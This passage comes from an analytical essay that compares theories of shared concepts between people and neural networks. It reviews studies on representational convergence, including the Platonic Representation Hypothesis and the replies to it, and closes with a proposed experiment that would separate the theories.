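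To pass on the concept, a sender provides a short seed for each part, such as a few pictures of dogs and a few of other things. The receiver then looks for the division that is cheapest to describe given the seeds. In Hu's example, someone points to a cat in the first frame of a video, and another person can follow it through the rest. The seeds can't be arbitrarily short. Putting the whole album on one side always costs at most K(I), so the cheapest division costs no more than that. The seeds and this description together are enough to reconstruct both parts. Therefore, ignoring small logarithmic terms,

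K(seed for A) + K(seed for B) ≥ K(A) + K(B) − K(I).

The seeds in the album must contain at least 50 kilobits in total, about the size of one small photograph. So a concept that someone can learn from very few examples must have low excess.

On this account, a person and a network share "dog" if the same seed examples lead both to pick out the same pictures. We can test this by giving both the same examples and then showing them new pictures, and either could fail the test. It is less certain that only one division fits. Hu proves that only finitely many divisions have an excess below a given limit, but the number the proof allows roughly doubles with each bit added to the limit.

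The main premise is that both agents use the same procedure to get from seeds to concepts. We can install the same procedure on two computers, but whether a person and a network generalise from examples in the same way is much of what we wanted to find out. No program can compute K for every string, so real agents must approximate it, for example with the probabilities that a language model assigns to text. Two agents with different approximations may draw different boundaries from the same seeds.

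Hu suggests a public server that would store seeds for concepts along with the exact procedure for growing them. Anyone could rerun the procedure or propose a division with a shorter description. Others could decode the shorter description to check that it works, though nobody could prove that it was the shortest. The rules would have to list every model and database that participants may use, because a program with thousands of dog pictures built in needs hardly any seed.

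Like natural latents, this proposal concerns what an agent can reconstruct. After seeing three examples, a network could pick out every dog in a photo album and still ignore dogs when it plans a route for a delivery van.

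## Evidence from comparing trained models and people

Most comparisons of trained models with each other or with people measure whether two systems treat the same things as similar. None of the three theories defines a shared concept this way, so these studies are only indirect evidence about the theories. An invertible change to a network's internal state can keep all its information while changing which pictures lie close together, so two networks could share a concept but differ in which pictures they represent as similar. Two networks could also represent the same pictures as similar but use the information differently.

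### Vision models and language models

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks trained on different kinds of data, such as pictures and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They tested this on 1,024 captioned Wikipedia pictures, giving the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model. For each item, they found its ten nearest neighbours in each model and measured what share were the same, which would be about 1% by chance. Stronger language models had a larger overlap with vision models.

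A second study from 2024 supported the hypothesis with a different test. In *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues fitted a rotation from a vision model's vectors for some objects to a language model's vectors for their names, then tried it on new objects. In the best case, the right word was among the 100 nearest, out of 79,059, for 64% of the new objects, and was the nearest for about 5%. When they shuffled the words or used only word length and frequency, the right word was among the 100 nearest less than 1% of the time. A rotation is a fairly inflexible map, so this is good evidence of shared structure. But most of the agreement was coarse, because 100 neighbouring words roughly make up a broad class of meanings.

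In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) showed that the nearest-neighbour results are coarse too. They kept the 1,024 queries but searched for neighbours among many more items. For the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the overlap of the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million, and the overlap for the single nearest neighbour fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept an overlap between 0.35 and 0.62, so agreement doesn't generally disappear in large collections.

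This can happen if two models sort pictures into the same 100 categories but order the pictures within each category independently. With 1,100 pictures, each category has 11, so the ten nearest neighbours of a picture are the other ten in its category, and the overlap is 100%. With 110,000 pictures, each category has 1,100, and the overlap falls to about 1%. If we compared the nearest 1,000 neighbours instead of ten, the overlap would be 91%. Koepke and colleagues likewise found that the overlap stayed stable when the number of neighbours was always 1% of the collection.

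With a million items, the link with stronger language models also disappeared for ten neighbours and came back for 10,000. The newest language models fit the original trend poorly. Those that beat the 2024 study's strongest model on tests of knowledge and reasoning did not have the higher overlap that the trend predicted.

An earlier version of *Back into Plato's Cave* tested agreement on categories separately from agreement on individual pictures, using 1,000 ImageNet classes with 49 pictures each and long captions. DINOv2's nearest neighbour belonged to the right class 46% of the time, and OpenLLaMA's did 58% of the time. They chose the same picture about 11% of the time, compared with the 2% expected if each had picked at random from the right class, so the models share some structure finer than categories. The revised version supports this, finding that the models' rankings of distances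 within a class agreed 77–85% as well as those of two vision models.

We can partly describe these results in terms of natural latents by treating a picture and its caption as the two observables. The category is then somewhat redundant, because each model can often recover it from the observable it receives. But nobody intervened on the models or tested whether the category mediates between the picture and the caption. It probably wouldn't, because a picture and a detailed caption also share the animal's pose and colour.

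### The replies from 2026

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues argue in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) that poor captions had hidden the trend in newer models. The correlation between a language model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and its overlap with a vision model was 0.46 with the original Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with careful human descriptions of the pictures. It was still 0.59 after they shortened the descriptions to a tenth of their length, so length alone doesn't explain the increase. Performance on school mathematics problems, which depend less on knowing what things look like, had no significant correlation with the overlap.

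This reply supports the trend only for coarse agreement, because the main results again use 1,024 items. The overlap was above 0.3 between vision and language models and about 0.5 between two models of the same kind.

Other replies examine which aspects of the representations agree. Suppose one model places a cat at distance 1 from a dog and a car at distance 2 from the dog, while another model has these distances as 1 and 10. The models agree that the cat is closer to the dog, but not on the distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models increasingly agree on which items are close together, but much less on how far apart they are. This pattern appeared both for nearest neighbours and for the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items, and the paper concludes that the models' global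 structure converges too.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that every such tree contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. These links made up about 88% of those the models shared, so the tree adds little to the nearest-neighbour results. They also question the opposite conclusion, by Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), that only local neighbourhoods converge. That conclusion depended on correcting the scores for chance. Shi and colleagues found that this correction could turn a positive trend with model size (0.68) into a negative one (−0.85) for the same representations. They consider global convergence an open question.

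To explain this pattern, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy propose in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that a model represents an object as a weighted sum of vectors for its attributes. The Golden Gate Bridge, for example, is part tourist attraction and part transport infrastructure. On this account, objects that share many attributes are close together in every good model, but the distances differ because models weight the attributes differently. They extracted sparse features from many models and found that these were often more alike across models than the original vectors. Comparing these features is closer to comparing concepts, since each feature could stand for one attribute, but it doesn't show that models use the features in the same way.

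Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis*, go further and claim that vision models are converging on the structure of language. They started from an item, found its neighbours in one model, and checked whether the neighbours of those in another model included the original item. They did 57.7% of the time in one direction and 56.6% in the other. The gap is small, and their simulations show that it can arise merely because one model packs its vectors more tightly. They use the information bottleneck to explain the gap, but they measured distances between vectors, not either of the two quantities the bottleneck trades off.

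*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared 16 language models on 800 reasoning problems and found that models with similar representations could still disagree in their reasoning. By one standard measure, networks with random weights were more alike than trained ones, so some of the similarity comes from the architecture. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) describes pairs of networks that had different training histories and then received the same further training. Their accuracies ended up within about a quarter of a percentage point of each other, but their internal representations remained measurably different.

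### When convergence can be proved

Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, explain a theorem from *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) about two deep linear networks, which can have different widths and depths. The networks learn the same targets from the same data, but each receives the data after its own invertible linear transformation. The two transformed versions of the data stand in for pictures and captions. After training, any layer of one network matches any layer of the other up to a rotation and a change of scale.

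This is surprising because most perfect solutions don't match, like the earlier networks with weights 2 and 3 or 1 and 6. But training by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights on small random samples of the data, approximately minimises

average loss + η × average squared size of the gradient,

where η is the size of the training steps. If the targets contain some noise, the gradient never vanishes completely. In a network that multiplies by a and then by b, the second term is proportional to a² + b². This is 37 for the weights 1 and 6, and 13 for 2 and 3. It is smallest, at 12, when both weights are √6 (or both are −√6). Training therefore favours one solution over infinitely many others that fit equally well.

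The theorem requires layers wide enough to represent the target function, noise that does not depend on the input, and networks that reach the best possible solution. Ziyin and Chuang also list ways to break the result, including training on unrelated data and using the whole dataset for every update. Bangachev and colleagues object that these networks are too simple to explain real ones. If every layer contains the same representation, the network is equivalent to one with a single layer.

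Shi and colleagues prove that linear autoencoders can permanently retain a trace of their random starting weights. More data doesn't remove this trace, but weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, does. So even in simple networks, convergence depends on the training method as well as on the world. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the theory, describes results for more general networks, and these results also require assumptions about how the data arose.

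The result closest to our three theories concerns models of how an environment responds to actions. In *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, Cifuentes (2026) considers agents whose models make nearly the same predictions about every sequence of actions. If each model is linear and as small as possible, all of them map approximately onto one common model. The error is at most proportional to the difference in predictions, if this difference is small enough. A similar result holds for models in which the last state, action and observation determine the next state. Without such restrictions, two models can behave alike even if their structures don't approximately match.

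Cifuentes's result is more encouraging than that of Nielsen and colleagues, whose networks made nearly identical predictions with unrelated representations, because Cifuentes requires the smallest possible model and predictions about actions. Whether trained networks contain models this small is an empirical question.

### Comparing mechanisms without naming them

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to determine whether two networks run the same algorithm without first identifying the algorithm. They consider two algorithms equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

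To test networks A and B, they make variants of A by altering components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. Then they check how well a linear map converts the representations of one network into those of another. If A and B run the same algorithm, B should be as close to A as A's own variants are. Let p_A be the share of trials in which a variant of A is closer to A than B is, and define p_B in the same way. The score is

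1 − |p_A + p_B − 1|.

If both shares are one half, the score is 1. If each network is always closer to its own variants, the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks they had built to detect whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. They made 100 networks for each of four algorithms that sort the numbers and two that count them. All the networks were at least 96% accurate. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of a sorting and a counting network averaged 0.01.

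They then compared language models on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Earlier research had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for this task and Pythia models another. The average scores within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92, and the average between models from different families was 0.13. However, models in the same family also share training data and much of their architecture, which could account for part of the difference, so the networks with known algorithms are better evidence.

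Sun and Toneva build on causal abstraction, but they use interventions only to make the variants, and they do the comparison itself with a measure of similarity. They prove that this measure constrains whether the algorithms are equivalent, but the constraint weakens when very different networks count as implementations of the same algorithm. With unrestricted alignment maps, the constraint becomes useless, for the reason Sutter and colleagues gave. The method also compares whole algorithms for a task, so it can't be used to identify which variable in one network matches which in the other.

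### Comparing models with people

Du, Fu and colleagues ran the largest study of similarity judgements, *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2025). They collected 4.7 million judgements from a language model and a model that also takes images, both now several generations old. For each judgement, the model picked the odd one out of three objects from a set of 1,854. The researchers found 66 dimensions that together predicted each model's choices, many of which they could interpret, for example as relating to animals or food. The dimensions resembled those that earlier researchers had derived from human choices, and partly matched activity in brain regions that respond to bodies, places and faces.

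These dimensions summarise the models' answers, so they need not correspond to variables inside the models. A language model could also have learned from text which objects people consider alike. Avitan and Golan showed that fitted dimensions are a weak test of which model represents things as people do. Unlike the colour-naming studies, this study did not measure how efficiently anyone compresses what they see. It therefore shows that people and models judge similarity in related ways, but it doesn't test the conditions of any of the three theories.

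Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach people a machine's concepts in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. The researchers looked for directions in its internal activations that distinguished its preferred lines of play from worse ones. They kept only directions that an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn from example positions and that were unusual in human games. Four grandmasters solved puzzles based on these concepts and then studied AlphaZero's solutions. All four did better on a new set of puzzles afterward.

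This resembles Hu's proposal, in which a sender passes on a concept with a few examples. But with only four players, we can't rule out that they simply got used to this kind of puzzle. Even if they learned more than that, they may have learned a different rule that leads to the same moves. A stronger test would use positions where the concept and the most plausible rival rules lead to different moves.

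### Shared data as a rival explanation

Networks and people may agree because the networks learned from things that people made. People choose what to photograph and what to write about, usually at the scale of everyday objects. A model trained on these photos and texts could learn human categories even if nothing in the world favours them over others.

Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues answer that their vision and language models learned from separate data, so the only thing the models had in common was the world. This is too strong, because the vision models that matched language best had learned to assign human labels to photographs. Models that learned without labels are better evidence. They matched language less well, but still far better than chance. However, even their training pictures came from ImageNet, which people had collected category by category.

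AlphaZero avoids this problem because it did not learn from human games. However, Schut and colleagues selected concepts that were unusual in human games, so their study is evidence that people can learn a machine's concept, but not that people and machines arrive at the same concepts independently.

Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and text-embedding models agree more about common words than about rare ones. This would happen whether more examples gave each model a more accurate picture of the world or of how people talk, so we can't tell from this result which explanation is right.

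A shared concept would be no less real if it came from shared data. Children also learn "dog" largely from other people. But the source of the agreement affects how far we can expect it to extend. If it comes from the structure of the world, models should also form recognisable concepts in areas that people have rarely described. Agreement about dogs is little evidence that they will if it comes from human records.

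### An experiment that would separate the theories

A direct test would start with a concept for which we can measure the errors of a natural latent. Suppose we pick a species at random from eight equally common ones, including dogs, and then pick two unrelated photographs of that species. The photographs, X₁ and X₂, are independent once we know the species G. We then train a simple readout of each network's internal state to give the same value for both photographs in a pair. The readout has at most eight possible values, and its training doesn't use the names of the species. We call its value for the first photograph L.

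The first redundancy error, H(L|X₁), is zero because the network computes L from that picture. For the second, we train a classifier to predict L from the other picture, and its average error in bits is an upper limit on H(L|X₂). The mediation error is usually hard to estimate, but here

I(X₁;X₂|L) ≤ H(G|L),

because the pictures share only information about the species. A second classifier, which predicts the species from L, gives an upper limit on the right-hand side. If the limits were 0.15 bits for redundancy and 0.1 bits for mediation in both networks, each network's latent would leave at most 0.25 bits of uncertainty about the other's, out of 3 bits for the species.

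Next, we apply the swaps from the combined test to the state behind L in each network. Then we repeat the procedure with sketches, and with untrained networks as a control. If the errors were small but the swaps failed, the concept would be shared according to natural latents but not according to causal abstraction. The reverse could happen if the networks used a distinction that only one of the pictures shows.

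We could also test which theory explains why the networks agree. We would train one group of networks to predict the second picture from the first, and another group to name the species. For half the networks in each group, we would blur the second picture so heavily that the species often can't be identified from it. If networks agree because the species is redundant, blurring should reduce agreement among the networks that predict pictures. It should not affect the networks that name species, because their relevance variable is the same with or without the blur.

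Nobody appears to have published this experiment. Grant swapped states between networks, and Sun and Toneva compared networks whose algorithms they knew, but none of them estimated mediation or redundancy errors. The calculation above also depends on knowing what the two pictures share. For ordinary photographs we don't know this, and a classifier's mistakes can make the mediation error look smaller than it is.
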